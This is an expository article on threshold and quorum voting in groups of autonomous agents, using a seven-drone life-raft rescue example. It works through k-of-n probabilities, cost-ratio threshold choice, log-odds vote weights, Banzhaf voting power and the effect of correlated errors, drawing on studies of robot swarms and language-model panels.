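# Threshold Voting in Groups of Autonomous Agents: How Individual Signals Become Group Actions and Where People Can Intervene

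## What a threshold rule is and where groups of machines use one

A threshold rule is a way for a group to decide whether to act. Members vote for or against an action, and the group acts once the sum of the votes reaches a level set in advance. Juries, shareholder meetings and many other human groups work this way. Colonies of bacteria and swarms of bees do something similar without ballots, and engineers have borrowed the idea for groups of robots, drones and computer programs. They usually do so to reduce error, because a group can make fewer mistakes than a single sensor or program, provided its members do not all make the same ones.

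### From signal to action

Seven drones search a flooded area for stranded people. One drone carries the group's only life raft, and at each promising spot the group must either drop it or fly on. Once the drone drops the raft, nobody can recall it. A human coordinator follows the search by radio.

A *signal* is what one agent observes or infers, such as a warm patch on a thermal image or a shape on a roof. The drone turns its signal into a *vote*, a statement for or against the action in whatever form the group's rule accepts, which here is yes or no. If a person is there, each drone votes yes with probability 0.8, so it misses one stranded person in five. If nobody is there, it still votes yes with probability 0.25, perhaps because a tarpaulin moved or a chimney was warm, and this is a false report. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees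 of AI agents*, use the same two probabilities to illustrate how panels of AI agents approve good and bad proposals.

A yes-or-no vote discards information, because the drone that filmed a waving arm and the drone that caught a blur send the same yes. *Weights* can restore some of the difference. A vote's weight is how much it adds to or subtracts from the total, and a designer might let the vote of the drone with the best camera count double. In the plain version of the example, every yes adds one and every no adds nothing.

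The *tally* is the running or final sum of weighted votes. For the seven drones, it lies between zero and seven, and it averages 5.6 when a person is there and 1.75 when nobody is. Individual tallies vary around these averages, so four drones will sometimes vote yes over empty water, and a person will sometimes get only three votes.

The *threshold* is the tally at which the group acts. Biologists and swarm roboticists usually call it a *quorum*. It can be a number or a share. Oddi, Reina and Trianni (2026) write it as a fraction of the swarm in *Stochastic Filtering for Quorum Sensing in Robot Swarms under Anonymous Communication*, which simulates swarms of 25 and 100 small robots. The choice matters when machines fail. A fixed threshold of four votes is a bare majority of seven drones, but if two drones crash, it becomes 80% of those left. The group then needs a larger share of votes to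 act, even though nobody decided that it should.

The simplest version is the *k-of-n rule*, under which the group acts if at least *k* of its *n* agents vote yes. With seven drones, *k* = 1 lets any single drone release the raft, *k* = 4 is majority rule and *k* = 7 requires unanimity. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) treats majority as one quorum among many, and often not the best one. Animals that watch for predators can use a quorum far below half. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* notes that the reaction of a few may send the whole group running, because fleeing needlessly does much less harm than missing a predator.

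The *trigger* is the moment when the tally reaches the threshold and the action starts. Two things can go wrong at this point. In a *false trigger* the group acts when it should not, and the raft lands on empty water. In a *missed trigger* it fails to act when it should, and the drones fly on past someone on a roof. Lowering the threshold makes the missed trigger rarer and the false one more common, so nobody can choose a threshold sensibly without some view of how bad each error is and how often the occasion for it arises. The *cost ratio* puts both into one number:

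cost ratio = (cost of a false trigger ÷ cost of a missed trigger) × (prior probability that the action is wrong ÷ prior probability that it is right)

Suppose that four out of five promising spots turn out to be empty. Before any drone votes, the odds are four to one that dropping the raft is wrong. Suppose also that the coordinator thinks leaving a person behind is four times as bad as wasting the raft. The cost ratio is then ¼ × 4 = 1, and the two error rates deserve equal weight. If half of the spots held a person, the ratio would fall to ¼, and the drones should release the raft more readily on the same votes. A designer who skips this calculation still sets a trade-off between the two errors by choosing a threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on software built around language models, makes this criticism of panels of such models, saying that a bare "three votes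 wins" rule "embeds a threshold without measuring either cost".

### Three families of rule

Threshold rules differ most in what happens to the votes before the trigger.

The simplest arrangement is to count votes once. All seven drones look at the spot, each votes yes or no without hearing from the others first, and the group decides by comparing the number of yes votes with the threshold. Marshall and colleagues analyse decisions of this kind, which they call single-shot, for groups whose members all want the same outcome. The mathematics of this arrangement is the best understood, because the result depends only on how the individual votes are distributed.

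Votes can also accumulate over time. Each drone reports when its search takes it over the spot, and each report changes a running tally, or *accumulator*. The accumulator is *leaky* if old votes fade, which makes sense when a person in the water may have drifted since the last look. *Quorum Sensing for Collective Action and Decision-Making in Mobile Autonomous Teams* (Sofge and Lawless, 2011) describes a simulation of a team that accumulates votes. Ten robots wandered over a grid of 50 by 50 cells that held ten buried mines. Each robot that recognised a mine added one to that mine's hit count, and could do so only once per mine. In the standard setting the quorum was three, after which the team announced the mine and went on searching. Such a team acts whenever the count reaches the quorum, not at a fixed time, so the designer has to consider how long a decision takes as well as how often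 it is wrong.

In both arrangements, one robot's report does not affect the next robot's report, but in other groups, votes respond to other votes. A drone that hears two yes reports might fly over to look for itself, or might vote yes on a fainter signal than it would have trusted alone. Biologists call this tendency a *quorum response*. *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks* defines it as individuals being more likely to do something when they perceive that some number of others have already committed to it. Designers can build such rules into robots. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), a robot may update its opinion by polling a neighbour. The paper also describes cross-inhibition, in which support for a rival option can make a robot give up its opinion before it takes a new one.

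Votes that respond to other votes can produce *positive feedback*, where votes for an action make further votes for it more likely. This makes the group faster and more cohesive. But seven drones may then vote yes because one picked up a signal and the other six followed it, and the tally looks the same as if each of the seven had seen a person.

Real groups often mix these arrangements. Golman, Hagmann and Miller (2015), in *Polya's Bees*, model ants, bees and perhaps neurons as an urn process that runs until it reaches a threshold. In the classic urn, someone draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. The tally builds up over time and also affects the next vote.

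### A leader, a planner or a count

The drones could decide without a threshold. One drone could lead, interpreting the other six drones' reports as it saw fit and making the decision itself. Or a computer on the ground could act as a central planner, combining every image into one picture of the flood and telling each drone where to go and when to release the raft. Parker points out in *Collective decision-making in decentralized multiple-robot systems* that a single agent is solely responsible for the decision in such systems, which keeps the problem fairly simple. Without a central decision-maker, the best decision is intractable to compute in the general case.

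Under a threshold rule, the votes, the weights and the threshold together determine the outcome, whereas a leader can hear six yes votes and still say no. This difference doesn't depend on where the computing happens. A ground station that adds up seven drones' votes and releases the raft at four yes votes is running a threshold rule, even though everything passes through one machine. The drones can run the same rule without a central machine if each keeps its own count.

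Most writing on swarms associates voting with decentralisation. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) divides the ways of commanding a military swarm into central control, a hierarchy of squad leaders, consensus by voting or auction, and coordination that emerges as each machine reacts to its neighbours. He says the decentralised forms react faster and have no central controller for an enemy to disable, but their specific actions are harder to predict.

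In *Drone swarms*, Vásárhelyi (2026) reports that operators control the largest real swarms centrally, both in shows and in military operations, and that commercial demand for large self-organising swarms never truly arrived. His research group flew 50 to 100 real quadcopters under decentralised control, and his company later built software for drone shows. Central control is easier to test and certify, and operators find it less stressful. He expects hybrid systems in which drones decide locally only where that brings a clear benefit. The raft may be such a case if the radio link is poor. If the link is good, the coordinator has reason to ask why the drones should vote at all.

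### From bacteria to robot swarms

In a meeting, a quorum is the number of members who must be present for its business to be valid. Biologists use the word for a population size that triggers a behaviour. Certain marine bacteria, for example, glow only when they are crowded. Each cell releases a signalling molecule, and the concentration rises with the number of cells. Above a certain concentration, the cells switch on the genes for light, so they respond to their numbers without any cell counting the others. *Effects of Natural Products on Bacterial Communication and Network-Quorum Sensing* dates the concept of *quorum sensing* to work by Fuqua in 1994. According to *Microbial quorum sensing signals, symbiosis, secrets and sabotage*, the term covered behaviours that only a sufficiently large population can perform efficiently.

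Researchers studying house-hunting ants and honeybees then adopted the term. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, used it to distinguish a quorum, which needs only enough supporters, from a consensus, which needs everyone to agree. The bees they studied began preparing to leave once they had a quorum.

Engineers had started borrowing ideas from biology by then. Sofge and Lawless mention a 2003 proposal by Wokoma and colleagues for organising sensor networks into clusters, and a 2005 scheme by Peysakhov and Regli that used the behaviour of ants to balance servers on a wireless network. Their own paper turned quorum sensing into a general method for robot teams. The robots search in parallel, and each can assess what it finds and express its assessment. Any robot can trigger the quorum decision, and all of them accept it. Sofge and Lawless argued that this differs from ordinary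 voting because it needs no overall tally, but their simulation kept a hit count for every mine, which is effectively a tally. When they raised the quorum from two hits to five, the time to find all the mines grew roughly linearly. They did not report false alarms, so the experiment does not show how much a higher quorum improves accuracy.

A standard problem in swarm robotics is the *best-of-n problem*, in which a swarm must choose the best of *n* options, such as nest sites or routes (Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo, 2017, *The best-of-n problem in robot swarms*). Here *n* is the number of options, whereas in a k-of-n rule it is the number of voters. A swarm of *N* robots has decided once at least (1 − δ)*N* of them favour the same option, where the designer sets δ well below one half. In a swarm of 100 robots, at least 90 must agree if δ = 0.1, and all must agree if δ = 0.

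An outside observer can apply this criterion to the swarm, but a robot in the swarm may not know that the number has been reached. Some designs therefore give each robot its own quorum test. Valentini and colleagues describe two such designs by Parker and Zhang. In one, robots looking for the brighter of two sites recruit others to their favourite, estimate its popularity, and commit when they detect a quorum. In the other, robots clearing debris must agree that the job is finished before any of them starts the next. A robot that thinks the job is finished asks its neighbours and commits once enough of them agree. This is a yes-or-no decision about a single action, so it resembles the raft more closely than most best-of-n work does.

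Panels of language models use the simplest form of the k-of-n rule when they check facts or review code, with each model voting to approve or reject.

### What there is to find out

How well such a group makes decisions about the raft depends on the threshold, the quality of each vote, and *error correlation*, the degree to which the drones are wrong about the same spots. If seven drones all mistake the same warm chimney for a person, their votes provide little more evidence than one vote.

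A group can also be right on average and still surprise the people who work with it. How predictable its action is, and how early anyone could have foreseen it, are separate questions from accuracy. They are harder to answer when votes accumulate without a fixed schedule or when agents react to one another's votes.

A threshold rule still leaves some decisions to people. Someone chose the threshold before the drones took off. During the flight, the coordinator may hold an *override*, the power to stop, reverse or replace the group's action. With this raft, an override only helps if it stops the drop before the release. The designer can also provide for *escalation*, in which the group passes a decision to a person instead of acting on it. For example, the drones might fly on with two or fewer yes votes, ask the coordinator with three or four, and drop the raft with five or more.

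## Counting and weighing votes taken at one moment

The single count is the easiest of the three families of rule to analyse. We assume for now that the drones' errors are independent, so if one drone misses a stranded person, the next is no more or less likely to miss them too. Machines that share software or cameras often make the same mistakes, in which case most of the figures below would be too optimistic.

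### The k-of-n formula

If each of *n* drones votes yes with probability *p*, the number of yes votes follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The probability of at least *k* yes votes is

P(at least k yes votes) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* drones out of *n*, and the rest of each term is the probability that those *j* drones vote yes and the others vote no. With *p* = 0.8, the formula gives the share of stranded people the drones find, and with *p* = 0.25 it gives the share of empty spots where they waste the raft.

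Majority rule requires at least four yes votes (*k* = 4). Over a person, the drones cast exactly four yes votes 11.5% of the time, five 27.5%, six 36.7% and seven 21.0%, for a total of 96.7%. Over empty water, they cast at least four yes votes 7.1% of the time.

| Yes votes needed (k) | Stranded people found | Raft wrongly dropped at empty spots | Best k when the cost ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|
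| 1 | 99.999% | 86.7% | below 0.0012 |
| 2 | 99.96% | 55.5% | 0.0012 to 0.014 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 24.4% | 0.014 to 0.17 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 7.1% | 0.17 to 2.0 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 1.3% | 2.0 to 24 |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.13% | 24 to 286 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 0.006% | above 286 |

A single drone finds 80% of people and gives a false report at 25% of empty spots. Seven drones with a threshold of three, four or five find more people and give fewer false reports. With a threshold of six, they almost never waste the raft on an empty spot, but they miss more than 40% of people, compared with 20% for a single drone.

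### Choosing k from the cost ratio

The last column follows from comparing adjacent thresholds. Raising the threshold from four to five changes the group's action only when exactly four drones vote yes. The stricter rule then loses a rescue if someone is there and saves a raft if nobody is. Exactly four yes votes occur at 11.5% of occupied spots and 5.8% of empty ones, so they are 1.99 times as likely if someone is there. The stricter rule is therefore better once the cost ratio exceeds 1.99. Li and Hai prove more generally that the best threshold is the smallest *k* at which this likelihood ratio reaches the cost ratio, provided that the likelihood ratio rises with the number of yes votes. It always does for independent drones. Each no that turns into a yes multiplies it by 12, so the switching points in the table are a factor of 12 apart.

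At the cost ratio of 1 from the earlier example, four votes is the best threshold. Over a hundred decisions, with a person at 20 of the spots, drones using *k* = 4 waste the raft 5.6 times and leave 0.7 people behind on average. With *k* = 5, they waste it once and leave 3 people behind. If leaving someone behind is as bad as wasting four rafts, the total harm is equivalent to 8.3 wasted rafts at *k* = 4 and 12.9 at *k* = 5.

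When exactly four drones vote yes, the probability that a person is there is only about one third, because empty spots were four times as common to begin with. The group still drops the raft, and rightly, because missing a person is much worse than dropping a raft on an empty spot. Anyone who judged the drones by how often the raft landed near somebody would wrongly think the threshold was too low.

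The coordinator doesn't need precise costs, because four votes is the best threshold over a twelvefold range of ratios. It is still four at a ratio of ¼, which applies if half of the spots hold a person. If nine spots in ten were empty, the ratio would rise to 2.25 and the best threshold to five. When costs are uncertain, Li and Hai suggest setting a plausible range for the ratio and checking which thresholds remain best across it.

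They also measured how much the choice of threshold matters, using 174,384 votes they collected from 28 language models that approved or rejected items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items and tested the thresholds on the other half, with cost ratios from ¼ to 4. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold from only the error rates and costs, as though the votes were independent, cut the loss to 52.50. Allowing for shared errors as well cut it to 50.77, so the first step accounted for four fifths of the improvement.

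### Condorcet's theorem and the second kind of error

Majority rule owes much of its reputation to the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority, where each member is right with the same probability *a*, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if *a* is above one half and zero if *a* is below one half. People have concluded from this that groups should pool opinions only when the individuals are fairly accurate, and that they should do so by majority.

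Marshall and colleagues argue that both lessons are wrong, because the theorem has a hidden assumption. It describes each member with one number, but a member facing a yes-or-no question can make two kinds of error. A drone's overall accuracy is really a mixture:

accuracy = share of occupied spots × true-positive rate + share of empty spots × (1 − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is how often the drone votes yes when someone is there, and the false-positive rate is how often it votes yes when nobody is. The two shares drop out of the formula only if the drone is equally accurate in both cases. Condorcet's theorem describes that situation, but Marshall and colleagues think most real decisions are different.

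When the two rates differ, the group needs a quorum between them. In a large group, the share of yes votes settles near the true-positive rate when someone is there and near the false-positive rate when nobody is, so a quorum between the two rates separates the cases almost perfectly. A quorum below both rates makes the group act nearly always, and one above both makes it hardly ever act, whether or not someone is there. For the raft, the quorum must be between 25% and 80%, so a majority works. With 25 such drones, majority rule would find 99.96% of people and waste the raft at 0.34% of empty spots.

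The condition guarantees less for a small group. Two votes out of seven is 29%, which is inside the interval, but a group using that rule wastes the raft at more than half of all empty spots. The interval rules out some bad quorums, but a designer still needs the table to choose among the rest.

Marshall and colleagues also describe groups in which a majority does worse than one individual, which can happen when the members are too ready to say yes. For example, drones with very sensitive detectors might each vote yes at 98% of occupied spots and 60% of empty ones. If half of the spots hold a person, one drone is right 69% of the time. A majority of seven is right only 64.5% of the time, although Condorcet's theorem would lead the coordinator to expect it to do better than one drone. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy falls towards 50%, because it votes yes at nearly every spot,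 occupied or empty. Requiring six yes votes out of seven, a quorum of 86%, raises the accuracy to 92%.

Relying on the theorem can also mean rejecting pooling that would work well. If only one spot in ten held a person, a single oversensitive drone would be right less than 46% of the time, and by Condorcet's reasoning a group deciding by majority would be worse still. But the votes contain plenty of information that majority rule doesn't use, and if all seven drones have to agree, the group is right 96% of the time.

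In the same paper, Marshall and colleagues find that a group should usually set its quorum *below* one half when false alarms are very harmful or the event is rare. This seems to contradict the table above, where more harmful false triggers push the threshold up. The results differ because the individuals in the paper adjust to the harm before they vote. An animal that loses a lot by fleeing needlessly waits for a strong signal, so its alarms are rare and reliable, and a few of them are enough. The drones in the table have fixed detectors, so any caution has to come from the threshold.

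This matters in practice because two people can each guard against the same error. Suppose an engineer retunes the detectors until a drone votes yes at 40% of occupied spots and 2% of empty ones. With a threshold of two votes out of seven, the group finds 84% of people and wastes the raft at 0.8% of empty spots, which roughly matches the original drones with a threshold of five. If a colleague then raises the threshold to five to reduce false triggers, the group finds fewer than 10% of people.

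Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derived the exact formula for the best quorum in 1997, for given error rates, prior probabilities and payoffs, and even for members of unequal skill. When a reviewer of their paper pointed this out, Marshall and colleagues accepted the precedent and said their own contribution was to let the individuals' error rates respond to the costs. For machines with a fixed detector, the 1997 formula is the one to use.

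### Unanimity and the single yes

The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied the rules at the two ends of the table as ways to run an organisation. In what they called a hierarchy, a proposal passes only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. As Li and Hai summarise the trade-off, requiring unanimity keeps out bad proposals but rejects more good ones, and a permissive rule accepts more of both.

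Under unanimity, seven drones waste the raft at one in 16,384 empty spots but find only 21% of people. If a single yes is enough, they miss one person in 78,125 but waste the raft at 87% of empty spots. Adding drones makes each rule's main weakness worse. With 25 drones, the group finds 0.4% of people under unanimity and drops the raft at 99.9% of empty spots under the single-yes rule. A designer who expects the group to grow should therefore set the threshold as a share of the votes rather than a fixed number.

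With empty spots four times as common as occupied ones, unanimity is the best rule only if wasting the raft is more than about 70 times as bad as leaving a person behind. The single-yes rule is best only if leaving a person behind is more than about 3,500 times as bad as wasting the raft. These drones carry only one raft, and wasting it may leave the next person without any, though a coordinator with many spare rafts might well accept the valuation that favors the single-yes rule.

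Extreme rules are also fragile when a single drone breaks. A drone stuck on no blocks every drop under unanimity, and a drone stuck on yes triggers every drop under the single-yes rule. A broken drone does less harm under majority rule, where one stuck on no lowers the share of people found from 96.7% to 90.1%, and one stuck on yes raises wrong drops from 7.1% to 16.9%.

### The best weight for an independent vote

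So far every vote has counted the same. To see how much a vote *should* count, compare how likely it is in the two cases. A yes is 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2 times as likely over a person as over empty water. A no is 0.2 ÷ 0.75 = 0.27 times as likely. If the votes are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole set is the product of the individual ones. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is a tally:

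- a yes adds ln 3.2 = +1.16
- a no adds ln 0.27 = −1.32

The group should act when this tally reaches the logarithm of the cost ratio, which is zero when the ratio is 1. A no vote lowers the tally slightly more than a yes vote raises it, because these drones miss people less often than they report people who aren't there.

Four yes votes and three no votes add up to +0.69, the logarithm of 1.99, the likelihood ratio that set the threshold earlier. So for seven identical drones, weighting the votes doesn't change the decision, and counting is the best rule.

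If a member has the same probability *p* of being right in both cases, its weight simplifies to ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the log-odds of its accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this weight for panels of language models, and Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, credit the rule to 1982 work by Nitzan and Paroush. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove a version for any number of answer options. If the votes are independent, no other way of combining them is right more often. A member that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so the group counts its yes as evidence for no.

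The log-likelihood tally also works better than a fixed threshold when drones crash. After two drones crash, a group that still needs four yes votes finds only 74% of people. In the log-likelihood tally, a missing drone adds nothing. Three yes votes and two no votes give +0.85, so the remaining five drones act on a simple majority and find 94% of people, with wrong drops at 10% of empty spots. Adding nothing for a missing drone is right only if crashes are unrelated to whether people are present. If drones tend to crash near buildings, where survivors gather, a missing vote is evidence that someone is there.

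Weights help when members differ in accuracy. If one drone is replaced with a better one that is right 95% of the time, whether or not a person is present, its vote adds or subtracts 2.94 and has about 2.4 times the influence of an ordinary drone's vote on the tally. At a cost ratio of 1, the best rule is to drop the raft if the better drone and at least three of the other six vote yes, or if the better drone votes no but at least five of the others vote yes. Compared with a plain majority, this rule reduces wrong drops from 4.4% to 1.3% of empty spots, but it also lowers the share of people found from 97.9% to 96.7%.

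*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives a formula for this gain. A standard upper bound on the group's error shrinks exponentially, and log-odds weights increase the size of the exponent by roughly twice the number of members times the variance of their accuracies. The approximation holds when members are only slightly better than chance. As in the drone case, weighting gains nothing when all members are equally accurate.

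### Weights from track records

The designer doesn't know a drone's true accuracy but can estimate it by flying the drone over dummies and empty water, where the answer is known, and counting its errors. A short test can be badly misleading. If a drone gets five out of five cases right, its estimated accuracy is 100%, which has infinite log-odds, so its vote would outweigh all the others. Researchers therefore cap the estimates. Stan and Napoletano keep theirs between 5% and 95% and also pull each member's estimate towards the group's average. About 25 cases with known answers were enough for their weights to give nearly the full benefit.

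Reliability can also be estimated without known answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a guess at each model's reliability, uses those guesses to work out which answers are probably right, scores the models against those answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. A model that often agrees with other reliable models gets a high weight. The method depends on models making mistakes independently, because models that share mistakes also agree with one another.

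Several recent experiments with panels of language models compare plain voting with weighting by track record. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tested a panel of three similar leading models and a mixed panel of seven. They scored each model on a fifth of the questions, penalizing confident errors heavily, and used the scores to weight the models' stated probabilities on the rest. Ai and colleagues inferred their weights from agreement among the models. Stan and Napoletano based theirs on questions with known answers, as did Rozza and colleagues in the comparison below.

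| Panel | Plain vote | Best single member | Weighted by track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mid-sized models checking claims (Stan and Napoletano) | 73.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Nine small models, mixed questions (Rozza and colleagues) | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Three leading models, hard exam questions (Zheng and Zhang) | 87.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Seven mixed models, hard exam questions (Zheng and Zhang) | 84.2% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
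| Four strong models, exam questions (Ai and colleagues) | 89.3% | 91.0% | 90.4% |

Weighted voting beat plain voting in all five panels, and it helped most where the members were least alike. Among nine small models, the weak ones could outvote the strong, so the plain vote scored twelve points below the best member. Weighting recovered ten of those points. Among three leading models, weighting added only one point, but on an easier exam the same three scored 94.2% with a plain vote and 94.0% with a weighted one.

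However, no weighted panel in the table beat its best single member by a clear margin, and three did worse. A designer who knows which model is best, and can always reach it, may gain little accuracy from a vote. A panel is more useful when nobody knows in advance which member is best, or when the best one may fail.

Rozza and colleagues did get a group to outperform its best member. They sampled each model's answer eight times and used the frequencies in the vote, which captured when a model wavered between two answers. This raised the unweighted result from 63.0% to 71.4%. Adding weights estimated without known answers raised it to 76.9%, two points above the best member. The drones could similarly send the detector's score for each image instead of a yes or no. This would need a better radio link but would preserve the difference in score between a waving arm and a blur.

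### Weights from stated confidence

A weight based on a drone's track record is the same at every spot, even though the drone sees some spots clearly and others through rain. If each drone reported how sure it was of each vote, its weight could change from case to case. A drone that reports an 80% chance of being right would get a weight of 1.39, and one that reports 99% would get 4.60. The drone at 99% would outweigh three opposing drones at 80%, so a single drone that overstates its confidence can decide the outcome.

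Language models overstate their confidence. In Stan and Napoletano's study, the panel's stated confidence averaged about 83%, but it was right 73% of the time. Weighting votes by stated confidence gave 73.2% accuracy, no better than the 73.4% from a plain vote. On the hard exam, Zheng and Zhang also found that averaging the models' stated probabilities with equal weights did slightly worse than majority voting, both for the three leading models (86.0% against 87.0%) and for the mixed seven (83.8% against 84.2%).

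*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models' ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 10, with the probabilities the models computed internally for their answers. Across individual questions in the classification tasks, the average correlation was only 0.135. Many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, which leaves no way to tell a strong vote from a weak one. Models trained to follow instructions were often worse calibrated, meaning their ratings were further from their actual success rates. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence to a small set of internal components that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably.

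Discussion before the vote doesn't solve the problem. In the groups of models studied in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose during deliberation by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 points when it was wrong. Groups that reached a wrong answer still reported close to 90% confidence.

Training can make stated confidence more useful. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares training methods by drawing many answers from one model and weighting each by its confidence score. Two methods produced nearly the same accuracy on single answers, but the one that rewarded informative confidence gained consistently more from weighted voting. So confidence is worth weighting once someone has checked it against known outcomes. For a drone, test flights can show whether a person is present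 in nine out of ten detections scored 0.9.

### Weight is not power

A member's weight is a poor guide to how much it affects the group's action. Suppose three drones remain, A, B and C, with weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the group drops the raft when the weights of the yes votes add up to at least 3. A can reach the threshold alone, but B and C together reach only 2, so their votes never change the outcome even though they hold 40% of the total weight.

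A voter is *pivotal* when its vote changes the group's action, given the other votes. A member's Banzhaf index is the share of all possible combinations of the others' votes in which it is pivotal. Some versions rescale the indices so that they add up to one across the group. With three drones, each faces four combinations of the other two votes. A is pivotal in all four, so its index is 1, while B and C are never pivotal and score 0.

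| Weights of A, B, C | Threshold | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 4 | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 2, 2, 1 | 4 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 5 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

If drones A, B and C have weights of 2, 2 and 1 and the threshold is 3, C has as much power as the others because any two drones can reach the threshold. If the threshold rises to 4, C loses all its power, though its weight is the same. A and B can reach 4 together without C, and neither can reach it with only C's help. A designer who raises a threshold to be cautious may therefore take away a member's power without noticing, and that member could be a person.

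Statistically optimal weights can also produce such a dictator. Ai and colleagues show that the optimal rule is more accurate than any individual member unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. If B and C are each right 70% of the time, A's weight exceeds their combined weight once A's accuracy passes 84.5%. Ignoring B and C is then the most accurate policy as long as A's accuracy holds up, but if A's lens fogs over, the other two cannot outvote it.

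Ai and colleagues also simulated four members with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. On two-option questions, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time, the best member 90.3% and optimally weighted voting 91.4%. The log-odds weights are 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. With these weights, the group departs from the best member only when all three others oppose it. The best member's Banzhaf index is therefore ¾. The others each have an index of ¼, so the 80% member has the same power as the 60% member despite having more than three times the weight.

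The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it reflects only the voting rule, not conditions in the flood. In the group with one better drone and six ordinary ones, the better drone is pivotal in 35 of the 64 combinations, or 55%. With the error rates in the example, its vote changes the outcome at 33% of occupied spots and 16% of empty ones, because the other six drones' votes are usually enough to decide the outcome.

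## Agents that make the same mistakes

The seven drones probably carry the same camera and run the same detector, so a chimney that fools one of them will often fool the rest. In the extreme case, the drones are perfect copies looking at the same image, and all seven vote the same way. The group then wastes the raft at 25% of empty spots under every threshold from one to seven, as a single drone would.

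Language models share mistakes too, even when different companies build them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. The overlap was greater between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

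### A shared component and a private one

Li and Hai describe shared mistakes with a *one-factor model*, which comes from the study of credit risk, where it describes loans that default together. Suppose a person is waiting at a spot. Each drone has a difficulty score there and votes yes if the score is below a cutoff. The score has two parts:

score = √ρ × shared component + √(1 − ρ) × private component

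The shared component is the same for all seven drones and varies from spot to spot. For instance, it is high where smoke hides the person from every thermal camera. The private component differs from drone to drone and covers problems such as a bad viewing angle or a dirty lens. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square roots keep the variance of the score at 1, so each drone finds the same share of people whatever ρ is.

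The cutoff has to be 0.84 to make that share 80%, because a standard normal variable falls below 0.84 in 80% of cases. If Φ(x) is the probability that the variable falls below x, then Φ(0.84) = 0.8 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84.

The *latent correlation* ρ is the correlation between two drones' scores. At ρ = 0 the votes are independent, and as ρ approaches 1 they become identical. ρ can have one value when a person is in the water and another when the water is empty, because the things that hide a person are different from the things that can be mistaken for a person.

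Now let the number of drones grow without limit. The private components average out, so the share of yes votes depends only on the shared component. Most drones vote correctly as long as that component stays below Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ, where *p* is one drone's accuracy. The majority is wrong in the remaining cases:

share of decisions that stay wrong = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ)

With an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the limit for the shared component is 0.84 ÷ 0.77 = 1.09. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.09 in about 14% of cases, so even an unlimited number of drones would miss about 14% of people. One drone misses 20% and seven miss 15%, so adding an eighth would help very little.

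*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* derives the same limit for panels of language models. Li and Hai also prove that if the correlation is positive both over people and over empty water, no rule based only on the votes can reduce the error to zero, however many members vote.

### What correlation does to the threshold

The table shows what happens if the seven drones have a latent correlation of 0.6 at both kinds of spot but each drone is as good as before.

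| Yes votes needed (k) | Stranded people found | Raft wrongly dropped at empty spots | Best k when the cost ratio is | The same range for independent drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 58% | below 0.19 | below 0.0012 |
| 2 | 94% | 41% | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.0012 to 0.014 |
| 3 | 90% | 29% | 0.37 to 0.64 | 0.014 to 0.17 |
| 4 | 85% | 21% | 0.64 to 1.1 | 0.17 to 2.0 |
| 5 | 77% | 14% | 1.1 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 24 |
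| 6 | 67% | 8% | 1.9 to 3.7 | 24 to 286 |
| 7 | 50% | 4% | above 3.7 | above 286 |

At a cost ratio of 1, four votes is still the best threshold, but correlation removes most of the benefit of having seven drones. The share of people missed plus the share of empty spots where the raft is wasted is 0.45 for a single drone, 0.10 for seven independent drones, and 0.36 for seven correlated ones.

When drones make the same mistakes, the extreme rules lose the protection that made them attractive. Under unanimity, the drones waste the raft at one empty spot in 26, compared with one in 16,384 when their errors are independent. Under the single-yes rule, they miss one person in 41, compared with one in 78,125.

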